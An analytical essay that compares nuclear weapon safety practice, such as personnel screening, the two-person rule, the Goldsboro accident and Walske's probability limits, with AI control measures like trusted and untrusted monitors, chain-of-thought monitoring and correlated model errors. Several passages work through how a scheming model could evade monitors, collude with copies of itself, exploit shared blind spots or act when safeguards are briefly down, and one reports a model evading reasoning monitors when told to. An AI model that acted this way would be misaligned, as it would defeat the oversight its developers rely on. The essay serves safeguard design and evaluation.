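Both the two-person rule and the permissive action link depend on most of the people being loyal. The Department of Defense's *Nuclear Weapons Personnel Reliability Program* (2015) sets out how officials check this. Before anyone starts work, a certifying official interviews them and reviews their security investigation, health records and personnel file. Drug testing is mandatory. Certified people must then report anything about themselves or their colleagues that might affect reliability, and investigators examine them again every five years.

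Wiese points out that the screening serves both halves of the always/never requirement. It removes people who might launch without an order and people who might refuse to turn their keys when ordered.

Officials can grant interim certification to someone whose investigation is unfinished, but they may not pair two such people. "Sigma 14" access covers information about how someone might defeat a weapon's use control, and a Department of Defense directive also keeps anyone with that access off two-person teams that could reach a weapon.

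AI developers have begun to screen models too. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published in September with the release of GPT-6 Astra, describes an alignment evaluation that can block a model from internal use. But a model may recognise the evaluation as a test, while an investigator screening a person can look at years of their life before they applied.

Military screening also selects for both loyalty and competence. Developers, by contrast, usually trust a model because it seems too weak to scheme well, and the same weakness makes it a worse reviewer.

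### A trusted monitor

Trusted monitoring assumes that the monitor is not scheming and that it is capable enough to detect harm in a stronger model's work. It is fairly cheap to run because a weaker model usually needs less computing power. However, people still have to review what the monitor flags, which can cost more than the computing, and a weak monitor may flag harmless work it does not understand.

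The second assumption becomes less safe as the agent gets stronger. As an invented example, suppose a scheming coding agent needs to get three harmful changes past the monitor, and the first alarm ends its access. If the monitor has a 90% chance of catching each change, independently of the others, the agent succeeds with probability 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1, or 0.1%. If the monitor catches each of a more capable agent's changes only half the time, the probability rises to 12.5%.

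The developer could replace the monitor with a stronger model, but would then need new grounds for trusting it. One proposal is a chain in which a trusted model oversees a slightly stronger one until the developer can trust that one too, and so on. Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025) estimated in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* that such chains would succeed between 9.4% and 51.7% of the time in four simplified games, when the final model was much stronger than the first overseer. A company would not accept odds like these as its only protection against a disaster.

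### An untrusted monitor

In untrusted monitoring, the reviewer can be as capable as the agent, or a copy of it, so it is more likely to understand the agent's work. The developer assumes instead that its precautions will stop the two from colluding. According to *Bounded Sovereignty and the Control Tax* (2026), a safety case for untrusted monitoring needs explicit assumptions about how the models might collude.

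An untrusted monitor costs more to run than a trusted one. If checking takes half as much processing as doing the work, using a copy of the agent as the monitor adds 50% to the computing bill, while using a model that costs a tenth as much to run adds 5%. The precautions and the tests of whether they work add further costs.

In untrusted monitoring, the reviewer can improve along with the agent, so it need not fall behind. But people, perhaps helped by weaker trusted models, still have to judge whether the precautions against collusion are working, and this gets harder as the gap in ability between these overseers and the two untrusted models grows.

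The two-person rule is weaker protection when both members of the pair are copies of one model. If one officer in a thousand would misuse a weapon, random pairing would put two such officers together in about one pair in a million. But if there is a one in a thousand chance that a model is scheming, and every copy has the same aims, the chance that both the agent and its reviewer are scheming is still one in a thousand.

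An officer who wants to misuse a weapon also has to recruit a partner, who will probably report the plan. That risk discourages the attempt, but copies of a scheming model might not need to recruit each other.

Pairing two untrusted models is like pairing two people who have only interim certification because their investigations are unfinished. The military forbids such pairs, even though the two people have separate lives and probably separate loyalties. An AI developer may have no better option, because nobody can yet complete the equivalent investigation of a highly capable model.

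Agents from the same developer do not always act together. Some of OpenAI's agents, for example, refused to join the attack on Hugging Face. But those agents were not acting as monitors, so their refusal is weak evidence that an untrusted monitor would report the agent it monitors.

### Checking the checker

Arms control raises a similar problem with equipment. Suppose two countries agree to dismantle nuclear warheads, and inspectors from one want to confirm that a sealed container in the other holds a real warhead. The host will not let them look inside, because the warhead's design is secret. They could use an instrument that measures the radiation and displays only "yes" or "no". But the inspectors would worry that the host had rigged it to display "yes" for a fake, and the host would worry that the instrument secretly recorded the measurements.

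In principle, the two countries could design the instrument together, build ten, draw lots to decide which one to use, and take the other nine apart. Suppose the host has rigged one of the ten and dismantling an instrument always exposes tampering. There is a 10% chance that the draw picks the rigged one for the measurement and a 90% chance that the inspectors discover it. Rigging more than one would guarantee that the host is caught, because at least one rigged instrument would be among the nine.

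Random selection adds nothing when the units are identical copies of one model. A company can confirm that the monitor it runs is the file it tested by comparing a short digital fingerprint of each. This would expose tampering after the test, but not a hidden aim that the model already had.

Inspecting the model's internals does not solve this either. An engineer can check each part of a radiation instrument against a drawing and ask what any extra part is for, but a model has no such drawing. Researchers can read all of its billions of numbers and still be unable to tell whether it is scheming. If they learn how to tell, having identical copies will become an advantage, because they will need to examine only one.

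The instrument also has the advantage of checking only one thing, so its designers can keep it simple. A monitor has to assess almost any work an agent might do, which a device simple enough to inspect fully could not do.

### Reading the model's reasoning

Many models write out their reasoning before they act, in what developers call a chain of thought. A monitor can read this reasoning, whereas a missile officer has no way to read a partner's thoughts. If the reasoning mentions a plan to do harm, the monitor may catch it before the agent acts, even if the action itself would look innocent.

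Monitoring a model's written reasoning works only if that reasoning reflects what the model is doing. OpenAI said in its September 2026 overview that GPT-6 Astra was less monitorable than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. When testers instructed Astra to avoid detection, it sometimes succeeded. OpenAI concluded that models of this class could, under adversarial conditions, evade monitors that rely on the chain of thought, and that developers need ways to audit a model that do not depend on its written reasoning.

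Gizmodo quotes a stronger phrase from the model's safety card, "a substantial decrease in chain-of-thought monitorability". It also notes that several OpenAI researchers co-authored a 2025 paper that called this kind of monitoring valuable but "fragile".

OpenAI answers that monitoring is one of several layers of protection. It considers the model's alignment the main safeguard against misbehaviour, and monitoring an additional one that also helps it find problems to fix. It has extended misalignment monitoring to all outside use in which Astra operates tools, at what it calls "significant compute cost". The company also says that Astra is better aligned than Sol. In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra received roughly half as many flags as Sol for the more serious kinds of misbehaviour.

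A drop in flags is evidence of better behavior only if the monitor still catches the same share of misbehavior. Suppose Sol misbehaved 100 times and the monitor caught 80 of them. If Astra received 40 flags, it might have misbehaved 50 times with the monitor still catching 80%, or 100 times with the monitor catching only 40%. Astra also did better in OpenAI's other alignment tests, which is some evidence for the first explanation. But a company that relies mainly on alignment needs a way to tell whether alignment has improved, and reading the model's reasoning was one of the better ways.

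Astra uses a "looped Transformer", a design that passes information through the same layers of the model repeatedly, so that more of the work can happen without being written down. Some outside experts told Fortune (2026) they feared that other companies would copy this design and take it further, until nobody could read a model's reasoning at all. This worried them more than Astra itself, and they did not necessarily blame the design for making Astra harder to monitor. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who now runs a forecasting organisation, urged Astra's developer to lead work on an industry standard for monitorability. Without one, a company that accepted lower performance to keep its models readable might fall behind one that did not.

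### Questions to ask about any monitor

A reviewer should first check who selected the monitor and on what evidence. The agent should have no say in the choice, and neither should a team that will miss its deadline if the monitor raises too many alarms. In the military's programme, a more senior reviewing official must screen the certifying official before that person may certify anyone else. A company could similarly have someone outside the product team decide which models count as trusted and record the reasons.

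The reviewer should next ask whether the monitor reads every action or only a sample, and whether it can read the agent's written reasoning. If the coding agent starts a program that runs for a week, a monitor that reads only the launch command will miss most of what happens. The reviewer should also ask how the company would notice if the reasoning became less informative in the next version of the model.

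The response to an alarm is just as important. Some nuclear weapons have an active protection system, which automatically destroys critical parts when it detects unauthorised access. A company would hesitate to give that much power to a monitor with frequent false alarms. The military's treatment of people is a better guide. A certifying official can suspend someone from nuclear duties, initially for up to three months, without starting to revoke their certification. A company could suspend an agent's access in the same way, before anyone has worked out whether the agent did anything wrong.

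Finally, the reviewer should list who can switch the monitor off. Switching it off should be possible, because a faulty monitor can stop all useful work, but it should take two people and leave a record that neither can erase. The list should cover software as well as staff, including the coding agent if it has permission to restart the monitor's server.

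## Checking that the safeguards do not fail together

A company may restrict its coding agent with a monitor, an approval step and a network block. If the same administrator password controls all three, an agent that finds the password can switch them all off. Engineers call this a common-cause failure, in which one event or shared flaw disables several safeguards at once.

### Multiplying small probabilities

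Weapon designers use two strong links partly because they could not prove that a single one met the Walske criterion of one in a million per accident. Wolfgang explains that the laboratories would need tens or hundreds of thousands of test parts to verify one switch to that level, far more than they would ever build for the weapons themselves.

A failure rate of one in a thousand is much easier to demonstrate. Multiplying the rates of two such subsystems gives one in a million, and multiplying the rates of three gives one in a billion, which is the limit for a weapon's whole lifetime in normal conditions.

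Multiplying the subsystems' failure probabilities is correct only if the failure of one subsystem doesn't change how likely the others are to fail. Weaver lists independence as a fourth principle of weapon safety, after isolation, incompatibility and inoperability, and warns that it gets harder to achieve as a design becomes more complex.

A simple formula shows how much a shared cause matters. Suppose each of two safeguards fails with probability p, and a fraction b of those failures come from a cause that defeats both. Then

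> P(both fail) ≈ b × p + ((1 − b) × p)²

The first term is the chance that the shared cause occurs. The second is the chance that both safeguards fail for separate reasons. If p is one in a thousand and b is 10%, the result is 0.0001 + 0.0009², or about one in ten thousand. That is a hundred times higher than the one in a million we get by multiplying the two failure probabilities, and nearly all of it comes from the first term.

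A third safeguard with the same weakness would barely help, because the shared cause would defeat it too. If b stayed at 10%, making each safeguard ten times more reliable would reduce the chance of both failing together only tenfold, rather than a hundredfold. With the original safeguards, the designer would have to cut b to 0.1% to lower that chance to about two in a million. Once a system has two good safeguards, looking for shared causes is usually more useful than adding a third.

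Fire is an obvious shared cause for a weapon's two strong links, which is why the design also needs a weak link.

### Goldsboro

The bombs that fell on Goldsboro in January 1961, each a Mark 39 with a yield of about four megatons, had no such protection. According to Parker Jones, the break-up of the aircraft and the fall defeated three of the four safety mechanisms on the bomb that landed nearly intact. *The final switch* (Wellerstein, 2013) quotes a 1987 Sandia review that traces what happened to that bomb.

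1. An arming pin held the bomb safe. It came out only if something pulled it sideways, and a cord ran from it to the cockpit so that the crew could do so. As the aircraft broke up, the weapons bay twisted and pulled the pin, which armed a generator inside the bomb.
2. The bomb fell out of the bay. This pulled out a cable, and the generator began to supply power.
3. Pressure switches operated as the bomb fell, the parachute opened, a timer ran and the batteries came on.
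4. The bomb hit the ground, and a crush switch sent the firing signal.
5. The ready/safe switch was still set to "safe", and the bomb did not detonate.

The review describes everything between the generator and the firing signal as "a natural consequence" of the fall. The pressure switches, the parachute and the timer each responded to the bomb leaving the aircraft and falling, so one accidental fall triggered all three, even though they look like separate steps.

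Suppose, with invented figures, that a designer had given each of the four mechanisms a one in a hundred chance of failing. Multiplying these would give a one in 100 million chance that all four fail. But once three had failed in the accident, the chance of a detonation was at least one in a hundred.

The other bomb's parachute did not open, and its arming sequence stopped earlier. The 1987 review states that the bomb's conventional explosive went off on impact, but Weaver and Wolfgang write that it did not. Searchers never recovered a part containing enriched uranium, and the government acquired rights over the land to prevent digging.

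People still dispute how close the first bomb came to detonating. Two Sandia reports from February 1961, published by the National Security Archive, support Jones's conclusion that the setting of one switch prevented a detonation. In an internal Sandia film that Wellerstein quotes, an engineer says such switches had operated inadvertently in about 30 other incidents. Robert McNamara, the defence secretary, told officials in 1963 that only "the slightest margin of chance" had averted an explosion.

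Michael Maggelet, co-author of a book on nuclear weapons accidents, argues on his *Broken Arrow* blog that neither bomb was close to a nuclear detonation. He counts two more safety switches that kept current from the firing circuit. He also points out that the ready/safe switch needed power from the aircraft and could not be turned by the bomb's own batteries. He writes that the firing circuit never charged in the three dozen or so cases where such switches moved by accident.

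The two extra switches are the weaker part of his case. According to the National Security Archive, the 1961 reports show that the bomb went through its normal arming sequence apart from the one switch, so the others may not have stopped it. His point about power is stronger, because it limits the danger to the moments before the bomb lost its connection to the aircraft. But a short circuit as the aircraft broke up could have supplied that power, and Jones considered this credible, as a reader noted under Maggelet's post. The same break-up pulled out the pin, so even the fourth mechanism was not independent of the others, and it held because no such short circuit occurred.

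### Twenty-seven programs for one problem

Shared causes are harder to see in software. In N-version programming, several people write the same program separately, and the system runs every version and uses the majority answer. The method relies on the programmers making different mistakes.

Knight and Leveson's 1986 experiment, reported in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, tested whether separately written programs fail independently. Twenty-seven students, nine at the University of Virginia and 18 at the University of California, Irvine, each wrote a program that reads simulated radar data and decides whether to launch an interceptor missile. They worked from the same specification and were told not to discuss it.

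Each program first had to pass its own set of 200 random test cases, so that testing would not remove the same mistakes from all of them. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 on a million random cases and compared the answers with those of another program that had already been through several million tests.

The programs were individually very reliable. Six never failed, and the worst failed on about 1% of cases. If their failures had been independent, two or more programs would have failed together on about 127 cases, according to Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026). They actually failed together on 1,255 cases, including two on which eight programs failed at once.

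Programs from different universities still did not fail independently. One Virginia program failed 2,297 times and one Irvine program failed 936 times. By chance alone they would have failed together about twice, but they did so 325 times.

Some of the shared mistakes were subtle. Four students compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which is equivalent in exact mathematics but not at a computer's limited precision. More than one student overlooked one of the ways three points can lie on a straight line. About half of the faults involved two or more programs.

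Knight and Leveson suggested that the programs failed together because some parts of a problem are hard for everyone, or because testing removes the unusual mistakes and leaves the common ones. They did not blame the specification, which researchers had already corrected in an earlier experiment. If testing does leave the common mistakes, it lowers p but raises b, and a thoroughly tested pair of programs will be less independent than an untested pair.

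Their result covers one small program, mostly written by people with little professional experience. But the student with the most experience of this kind of software also made several of the common mistakes. Knight and Leveson concluded only that the method may be less reliable than the multiplication suggests, not that it is useless.

Forty years later, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus gave the same specification to AI coding agents (*N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, 2026). They tried 69 combinations of agent, model and programming language, and 48 produced a program that passed the 200 cases. On a million further cases, two or more programs failed together 429 times, against about 115 expected. Many of the programs had the same mistake, using the circle through three points where the specification called for the smallest circle that contains them.

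Majority voting still reduced the average number of failures, from 387 for a single program to 131 for a group of three. However, more than half of the single-program average came from one very bad program, which two better ones could easily outvote. The worst groups of three still failed 419 times, because at least two of their members were wrong on the same cases.

### How often different AI models make the same mistake

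A company that uses one AI model to check another depends on the two having different weaknesses. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) examined the answers of more than 350 models. On one public leaderboard, with 71 models and three wrong options per question, two models that both answered wrongly chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with the 33% expected from random choice.

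Kim and colleagues found that more accurate models shared more of their errors, even when different companies had built them. This is a problem for untrusted monitoring, which is attractive because the monitor can be as capable as the agent. When the researchers had models grade other models' answers, the graders overrated models less accurate than themselves because they accepted wrong answers they would have given too. A monitor could likewise approve a flawed change to a program because it would have made the same mistake.

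Asking more models may not solve the problem. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models got 84.3% of questions right, while the best single model got 90.5%. At least one of the 15 was right on 98.4% of the questions, but the vote did not always select the correct answer. In *ClinEdge* (2026), a test built from difficult medical cases, all seven AI systems missed the same second fracture on one hip X-ray. None of the systems expressed uncertainty on the cases it failed.

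None of these figures estimates b. Agreement on a wrong answer shows that two models made the same mistake when both were wrong, but not how often both were wrong. *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues, 2026) comes closer, because it counts the tests that both programs in a pair failed. The study used twelve models and 224 programming problems. Voting among five programs raised reliability from 88% to 91%, which was 44% of the gain that independent failures would have given. When all the programs came from one model, that share was below 30%.

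So using different models is better than using copies of one model, but their errors are still far from independent. These studies measured unintentional mistakes in answering questions and writing code. Two monitors' mistakes might overlap more or less when the task is to spot sabotage.

### Blind spots and cooperation

A blind spot shared by two models is like an ordinary engineering fault, such as the same crack in two parts from one batch. It arises without coordination between the models, and engineers can estimate how often it makes both fail by testing them on the same cases.

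Models that talk to each other can also fail together. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) distinguishes conformity, in which agents adopt a wrong answer because others have given it, from errors that agents share because they run on the same model. A company can reduce conformity by having each reviewer record a verdict before seeing the others'.

Safeguards can also fail together because the components deliberately cooperate. A software company can stop a dishonest engineer from choosing a friendly reviewer by assigning one at random. But as Shlegeris points out in *Is AI takeover like a nuclear meltdown?*, random assignment is useless when every available reviewer is a copy of the same scheming model.

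Tests of ordinary mistakes would not reveal such cooperation. Two scheming models might make different errors on a thousand practice cases, giving an estimate of b close to zero, and then both let through a harmful change. Conversely, two harmless copies of a model may have all the same blind spots without cooperating. A company therefore needs separate evidence about cooperation and shared blind spots. Choosing a differently trained monitor should reduce shared blind spots, but both models could still be scheming.

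Shared blind spots are dangerous even if the monitor is honest, because a scheming agent that had discovered one could exploit it every time.

### Checks for independence

Testing alone cannot show that two very reliable safeguards are independent. *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, which Butler and Finelli wrote for NASA, makes this argument about separately written programs. If two safeguards are independent and each fails once in a thousand times, a million tests will produce about one joint failure, which is too few to support a conclusion. The company also has to look at how the safeguards work and what they have in common.

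The company can start by checking who made each safeguard. Using another developer's model as the monitor is sensible but may help only a little. Kim and colleagues found that, on the leaderboard described above, sharing a developer raised models' agreement on wrong answers by only about two percentage points. The company should also look for shared contractors, such as Irregular, which was involved in the hacking tests at Anthropic, Meta and Google.

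Training data is harder to check, because developers rarely publish a full account of what they used. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (Tieman and Markou, 2026) suggests an indirect test that needs only the models' answers. A compression program shrinks text by finding repeated patterns. If it shrinks two models' answers much better together than separately, the models probably produce text in similar ways. After allowing for chance, the least similar pairs among 38 models had about half as much shared failure as the most similar pairs. The link was weak for individual pairs, so although the test might help a company choose between two monitors, it cannot certify that either is independent of the agent.

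Safeguards can also fail together because they use the same information. If the monitor and the approving engineer both rely on the agent's summary of a change, one false summary misleads both. The monitor should read the commands the agent ran, and the engineer should read the exact text of the change.

The most useful way for safeguards to differ is in how they work. A persuasive explanation might fool both a monitor and an engineer, but a network block does not depend on explanations. A mistake in the network settings would not make the monitor worse at reading code. The monitor and the network block may still share a password, a server or a power supply. The company can find some of these shared dependencies by disabling them one at a time on a test system and recording which safeguards stop working.

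For two monitors, it can also estimate b directly. Suppose engineers plant 1,000 harmful changes, and each monitor misses 100 of them. If the misses were independent, about ten changes would get past both monitors. If 40 do, the formula gives a b of about 36%. This estimate covers only the kinds of harm the engineers thought to plant, and only monitors that are trying to catch it.

A company with no evidence about b should assume that it could be 100%. If two safeguards each fail once in a thousand times, the company can then claim only a one-in-a-thousand failure rate for the pair. With good evidence that b is no more than 10%, it can claim about one in ten thousand.

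## Setting a numerical safety target

Someone has to decide how much risk the company should tolerate before anyone can judge whether safeguards with a failure rate of one in ten thousand are good enough. American officials worked on the same question for more than a decade before Carl Walske set the limits that weapon designers still use.

### Bombs and natural disasters

In 1955 an Army office tried to find an acceptable rate of accidental nuclear explosions by studying natural disasters. Its analysts estimated what size of nuclear explosion would have done as much harm as each major American disaster of the previous fifty years, then plotted how often disasters of each size had occurred. They reasoned that the country could survive nuclear accidents at a similar rate because it had survived these disasters.

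The Armed Forces Special Weapons Project, the military agency that handled nuclear weapons, built on these figures in a secret 1957 report, *Acceptable Premature Probabilities for Nuclear Weapons*. The report's peacetime rates were about a tenth of the natural disaster rate.

| Explosive yield | Accidents tolerated per year in the United States | Chance of at least one in ten years |
|---|---|---|
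| Above 10 megatons | 0.00001 | 0.01% |
| 1 to 10 megatons | 0.00005 | 0.05% |
| 100 to 1,000 kilotons | 0.0003 | 0.3% |
| 10 to 100 kilotons | 0.002 | 2% |
| 1 to 10 kilotons | 0.008 | 8% |
| 0.1 to 1 kiloton | 0.05 | 39% |

At these rates, a bomb as powerful as the two that fell at Goldsboro would go off by accident once every 20,000 years. But the rates for all sizes add up to about 0.06 accidental nuclear explosions a year, or a 45% chance of at least one in a decade. The 1957 report called the figures satisfactory above one kiloton and recommended a stricter limit only for the smallest weapons.

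The analysis was also rough. Martin Hellman tried to reconstruct the table in *Comments on and Analysis of 1957 Sandia Report*, although he does not endorse its comparison with natural disasters. The area an explosion destroys grows with the two-thirds power of its yield, so a bomb ten times as powerful destroys about 4.6 times the area, and the tolerated rate should fall by the same factor. In the table, it falls by a factor of four to seven.

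Hellman also worked out how many deaths the Army must have expected from a single explosion. He divided 500, his estimate of annual American deaths from natural disasters, by the rate for the largest weapons and got 50 million, which he called ridiculous. However, he treated the peacetime rates as equal to the natural disaster rate. They were about a tenth of it, so the implied toll is nearer 5 million, which is still high but less absurd.

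A better objection, which the 1957 report itself raised, is that people tend to accept earthquakes and floods as tragic but unavoidable, whereas they would blame a nuclear accident on the "irresponsible" military and scientists. An AI developer could expect the same reaction, so comparing death tolls would not settle what the public will tolerate.

### Per weapon or per stockpile

The Army's rates applied to the whole country for a year, but a designer works on one weapon. The Armed Forces Special Weapons Project used a simple formula to convert the national limits into limits for a single weapon.

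> limit per weapon lifetime = (accidents tolerated per year × years in the stockpile) ÷ number of weapons

For the largest weapons, assuming a ten-year life and a hypothetical stockpile of 1,000, the lifetime limit is one in ten million per weapon. With 10,000 weapons, it would be one in 100 million. An engineer who mistook the national rate of one in 100,000 a year for the lifetime limit on each of those 10,000 weapons would allow a thousand times the intended risk.

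The requirements for particular weapons were just as easy to misread. One proposal from that period allowed a one in 200,000 chance of detonation during storage and handling, excluding human error and fire. Another allowed one in 100,000 and excluded only human error. Because the exclusions differed, nobody could tell from these figures which weapon would be safer. Both figures also excluded what was probably the largest danger, since the 1957 report assumed that human error was about ten times as likely as component failure to set off a weapon. The report acknowledged that this ratio was based on limited knowledge and "educated guesses".

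The report recommended a goal of limiting the risk to one in ten million per weapon over its time in the stockpile, from all causes including sabotage. If meeting that goal would make a weapon unusable, the report offered looser limits. For weapons ready for use, these were one in 50,000 for yields above ten kilotons and one in 10,000 for yields below that.

Weaver puts the resulting risk per decade, for weapons loaded onto aircraft, at one in five for a hydrogen bomb and 100% for an atomic bomb. Those figures match the average number of accidents the looser limits would allow among 10,000 weapons of each kind, which is 0.2 for hydrogen bombs and one for atomic bombs. But if the weapons are independent, an average of one accident means the chance of at least one is about 63%, not 100%.

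### The letter of March 1968

By the late 1960s, according to Weaver, it was often unclear whether a stated probability applied to one weapon or all of them, or to a year or a lifetime. Some agencies assumed that an accident had happened and calculated the chance that it would cause a nuclear explosion, while others multiplied that chance by the probability of the accident.

Walske settled both questions in a letter to Brigadier General Edward Giller of the Atomic Energy Commission, the civilian agency responsible for developing the weapons. *Turning Point* (Ullrich, 2017) dates the letter to 14 March 1968 and gives its title as "Standards for Warhead and Bomb Premature Probability MC Paragraphs". "MC" stands for military characteristics, the formal requirements for a weapon. The chance of a premature detonation must not exceed one in a billion per weapon lifetime in normal environments,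 or one in a million per accident or exposure in abnormal environments.

The limit for abnormal environments assumes that an accident has already happened, so designers cannot count the rarity of accidents toward meeting it.

One argument for multiplying in the probability of an accident is that the public bears the total risk. But that probability depends on how the military uses the weapon, which designers do not control. A weapon might have a one in 1,000 chance of being in a crash during its life and a one in 1,000 chance of exploding if it is, for a total risk of one in a million. If the Air Force then puts the weapon on airborne alert and crashes become ten times as likely, the total risk also rises tenfold, although the weapon has not changed. The weapon would fail Walske's rule by a factor of 1,000 even before the alert.

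Walske also required "one-point safety", which is conditional too. If the conventional explosive goes off at a single point, as it might in a crash, the chance of a nuclear detonation must be below one in a million.

The Department of Energy's order of August 2026 still uses all three numbers, but with different wording. Walske's limits covered only detonations caused by malfunctioning components, and the order drops that restriction. It applies the one-in-a-million limit to each "credible" accident, so someone has to decide which accidents are credible. The 1957 goal set the same limit for sabotage as for everything else, whereas the order deals with deliberate misuse through its classified delay times.

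The two main limits allow about the same total risk. The United States had roughly 30,000 nuclear weapons in the late 1960s. If each had a one in a billion chance of detonating in normal conditions during its lifetime, the chance that at least one would do so was about 3 in 100,000. If each of the 32 accidents that Donnell counts had involved one weapon that met the limit for abnormal environments, the combined chance of a nuclear explosion would also have been about 3 in 100,000.

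### Given that the model is scheming

AI control researchers ask a question of the same form as Walske's: how probable is a catastrophe, given that the model is scheming? The old dispute about accidents has a parallel here, over whether to multiply that probability by the probability of scheming.

> chance of a catastrophe from scheming = chance that the model is scheming × chance of a catastrophe if it is

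If a developer puts the chance of scheming at 1%, and its safeguards would fail against a scheming model one time in 1,000, the chance that the model schemes and the safeguards fail is one in 100,000. A developer that put the chance of scheming at 0.01% could reach the same figure with safeguards that failed one time in ten, but it would be relying almost entirely on its opinion that the model is unlikely to scheme.

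The case against multiplying probabilities is stronger for AI than it was for nuclear weapons. The military could estimate how often crashes and fires happened from its records, but AI developers have no such record for scheming, and good behaviour in tests is weak evidence against it.

Crashes happen to one aircraft at a time, so a large fleet has some every few years and the average rate is a useful measure of risk. Copies of an AI model, by contrast, probably share their aims, so a 1% chance that the model is scheming means a 99% chance that no copy is hostile and a 1% chance that all of them are. If they are all hostile, the safeguards have to contain a hostile model every day until somebody notices.

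The conditional question is harder to state for AI. Military documents describe the abnormal environments a weapon may encounter, such as fires and lightning. The condition "the model is scheming" does not specify how capable the model is or what it knows about its safeguards. A conditional target for AI has to specify both, because either could greatly change the answer.

A developer still needs the total to decide whether a model is worth using at all, or how strict the conditional limit should be, but should not use the total to excuse weak safeguards.

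### Thirty thousand agents

One in a billion is a very low probability for a weapon, but it may not be for an AI agent. If a developer runs 30,000 agents at once, as many as there were weapons, and each takes 1,000 actions a day, they would take about 11 billion actions a year. If one action in a billion causes a disaster, there would be about 11 disasters a year.

For the weapons, the same number gave a risk of 3 in 100,000 for the entire stockpile over a weapon's lifetime. Wolfgang writes that a weapon may stay in service for 30 years or more, so the risk is about one in a million a year. To match that, the agents would need a limit of about one in 10^16 per action.

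Even the figure of 11 a year assumes that disasters are spread randomly among the actions, which is reasonable for mistakes but not for a model that can choose when to act. Suppose that for one action in a billion, all the safeguards are down at once, perhaps because the monitor is restarting while someone has misconfigured the approval step. That gives 11 openings a year. A harmless model that makes a dangerous mistake in one action in 10,000 would make one during an opening about once in 900 years. A scheming model that could recognise an opening could act at the first one, which would come after about 33 days on average.

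The openings are equally common in both cases, so the safeguards' failure rate per action is the same whether disasters are expected every 900 years or every 33 days. A scheming model also would not necessarily cause 11 disasters a year, because the developer would presumably shut it down after the first.

For a scheming model, a better unit is the whole deployment, which covers all copies of the model from the developer's first use until retirement. This resembles a weapon's lifetime, except that thousands of copies share it. Walske's limit applies to each weapon, so the total risk grows with the stockpile. But under a limit on the whole deployment, a developer that doubles its number of agents has to improve its safeguards to stay within the limit.

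### What developers and governments have stated

AI developers' published thresholds mostly concern what a model can do, not how likely a disaster is. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) describes the companies' frameworks as lists of "tripwire capabilities". When a model reaches one, the company has to respond, for instance by adding safeguards or halting deployment. Hastings-Woodhouse found that some thresholds were not well defined. Anthropic had not yet specified which capabilities would put a model at its fourth safety level, although it expected to reach that level within two years. In the version she examined, xAI had named its tests but had not set the scores that would trigger a response.

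The frameworks did include some numbers, but these determined when to test. Hastings-Woodhouse reports that OpenAI's framework called for new evaluations each time "effective compute" doubled. This measure combines training compute with improvements in efficiency. Anthropic tested at every fourfold increase, and Google DeepMind at every sixfold increase. Over a 64-fold increase, OpenAI would therefore test six times, Anthropic three times and Google DeepMind twice. More frequent testing gives earlier warning but does not define an acceptable result.

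OpenAI claimed that its public product's setup made its models over 100 times less likely to compromise infrastructure. This figure is relative, so the remaining risk depends on the starting rate. A hundredfold reduction would turn 10% into 1 in 1,000, or 0.1% into 1 in 100,000. The claim does not include a rate that OpenAI would consider safe enough.

Governments have not set a numerical safety target either. A 2023 US executive order required companies to report on models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, but the government withdrew it in January 2025. Guidance from the National Institute of Standards and Technology recommends that companies determine their own "risk tolerances". *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (Khlaaf and West, 2025) finds that efforts at the United Nations also lack specific limits.

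A verbal rating such as "low" is even harder to check. One reader may take it to mean one in a hundred and another one in a million, and both can claim to agree with the developer. Weaver quotes similar language from the military, which said after accidents that the chances of an accidental nuclear explosion were "so remote that they can be ruled out completely". Yet the 1957 report had recommended limits that would have permitted a substantial risk in every decade.

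### Who should choose the number

Khlaaf and West think that society, not developers, should decide how much risk from AI is acceptable. They draw on Chauncey Starr, a nuclear engineer and pioneer of risk analysis, who held that in a democracy a technical expert's role ends with measuring the risk. They accuse AI companies and AI safety organisations of using an arms race with China and speculation about human extinction to justify looser standards for military AI.

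Khlaaf and West have a good point about conflicts of interest, since a company that sets its own limit can choose one it already meets. The history of weapon surety gives less support to their claim that the United States has largely set its safety thresholds through broad democratic deliberation. The 1957 report was secret, and Walske set his criteria in a letter from one official to another. Those criteria have lasted 58 years without that kind of deliberation, although this does not make them legitimate.

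Starr's target also shows how easily a threshold can be misstated in print. Khlaaf and West quote his design target for nuclear power as 10^-8 deaths per person per year, "0.1 deaths/yr/million". But 10^-8 is 0.01 deaths per million, so one of the two figures is wrong by a factor of ten.

Hastings-Woodhouse would divide the work differently in a future where the American government runs a single project to build AI that matches or exceeds people at every cognitive task. The project would define risk thresholds beyond which development must stop. A monitoring team, separate from the people managing the risks, would estimate the probability of catastrophe at each checkpoint. She also wants staff to report dangerous capabilities well before a model reaches the level that would halt the project. Private companies could adopt the separate team and the early warning without such a project.

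### For and against a number

The best argument for a numerical threshold is that it forces people to state how much risk they will accept. Walske's letter made everyone use the same units, even though nobody could yet reliably calculate whether a weapon met the limits. A number also lets engineers divide up the permitted risk. The 1957 report, for instance, reserved a tenth of its total for component failure, which gave weapon designers a limit for the risk they controlled.

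Estimating a risk can be useful even when people distrust the result. Critics attacked the American government's *Reactor Safety Study* (WASH-1400), which estimated the probability of accidents at nuclear power stations. *The Origins of the Reactor Safety Study* (Wellock, 2021) reports that the study regained its credibility because it had identified weaknesses that later led to the accident at Three Mile Island. However, reactors don't try to defeat their operators, so the study's success is little evidence about the usefulness of estimates for a scheming model.

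A number can also make a guess look like a measurement. The 1957 report proposed limits that looked exact but rested on a guess about human error. A formula can make a bad outcome look acceptable, as the comparison with natural disasters did for small nuclear explosions. A formula may also not suit the worst outcomes. Hellman applied the Army's reasoning to a nuclear war that killed 100 million Americans and got a tolerable rate of one in 200,000 a year. He notes that some people reject counting expected deaths when the outcome is human extinction. The same objection applies to AI if it could cause extinction.

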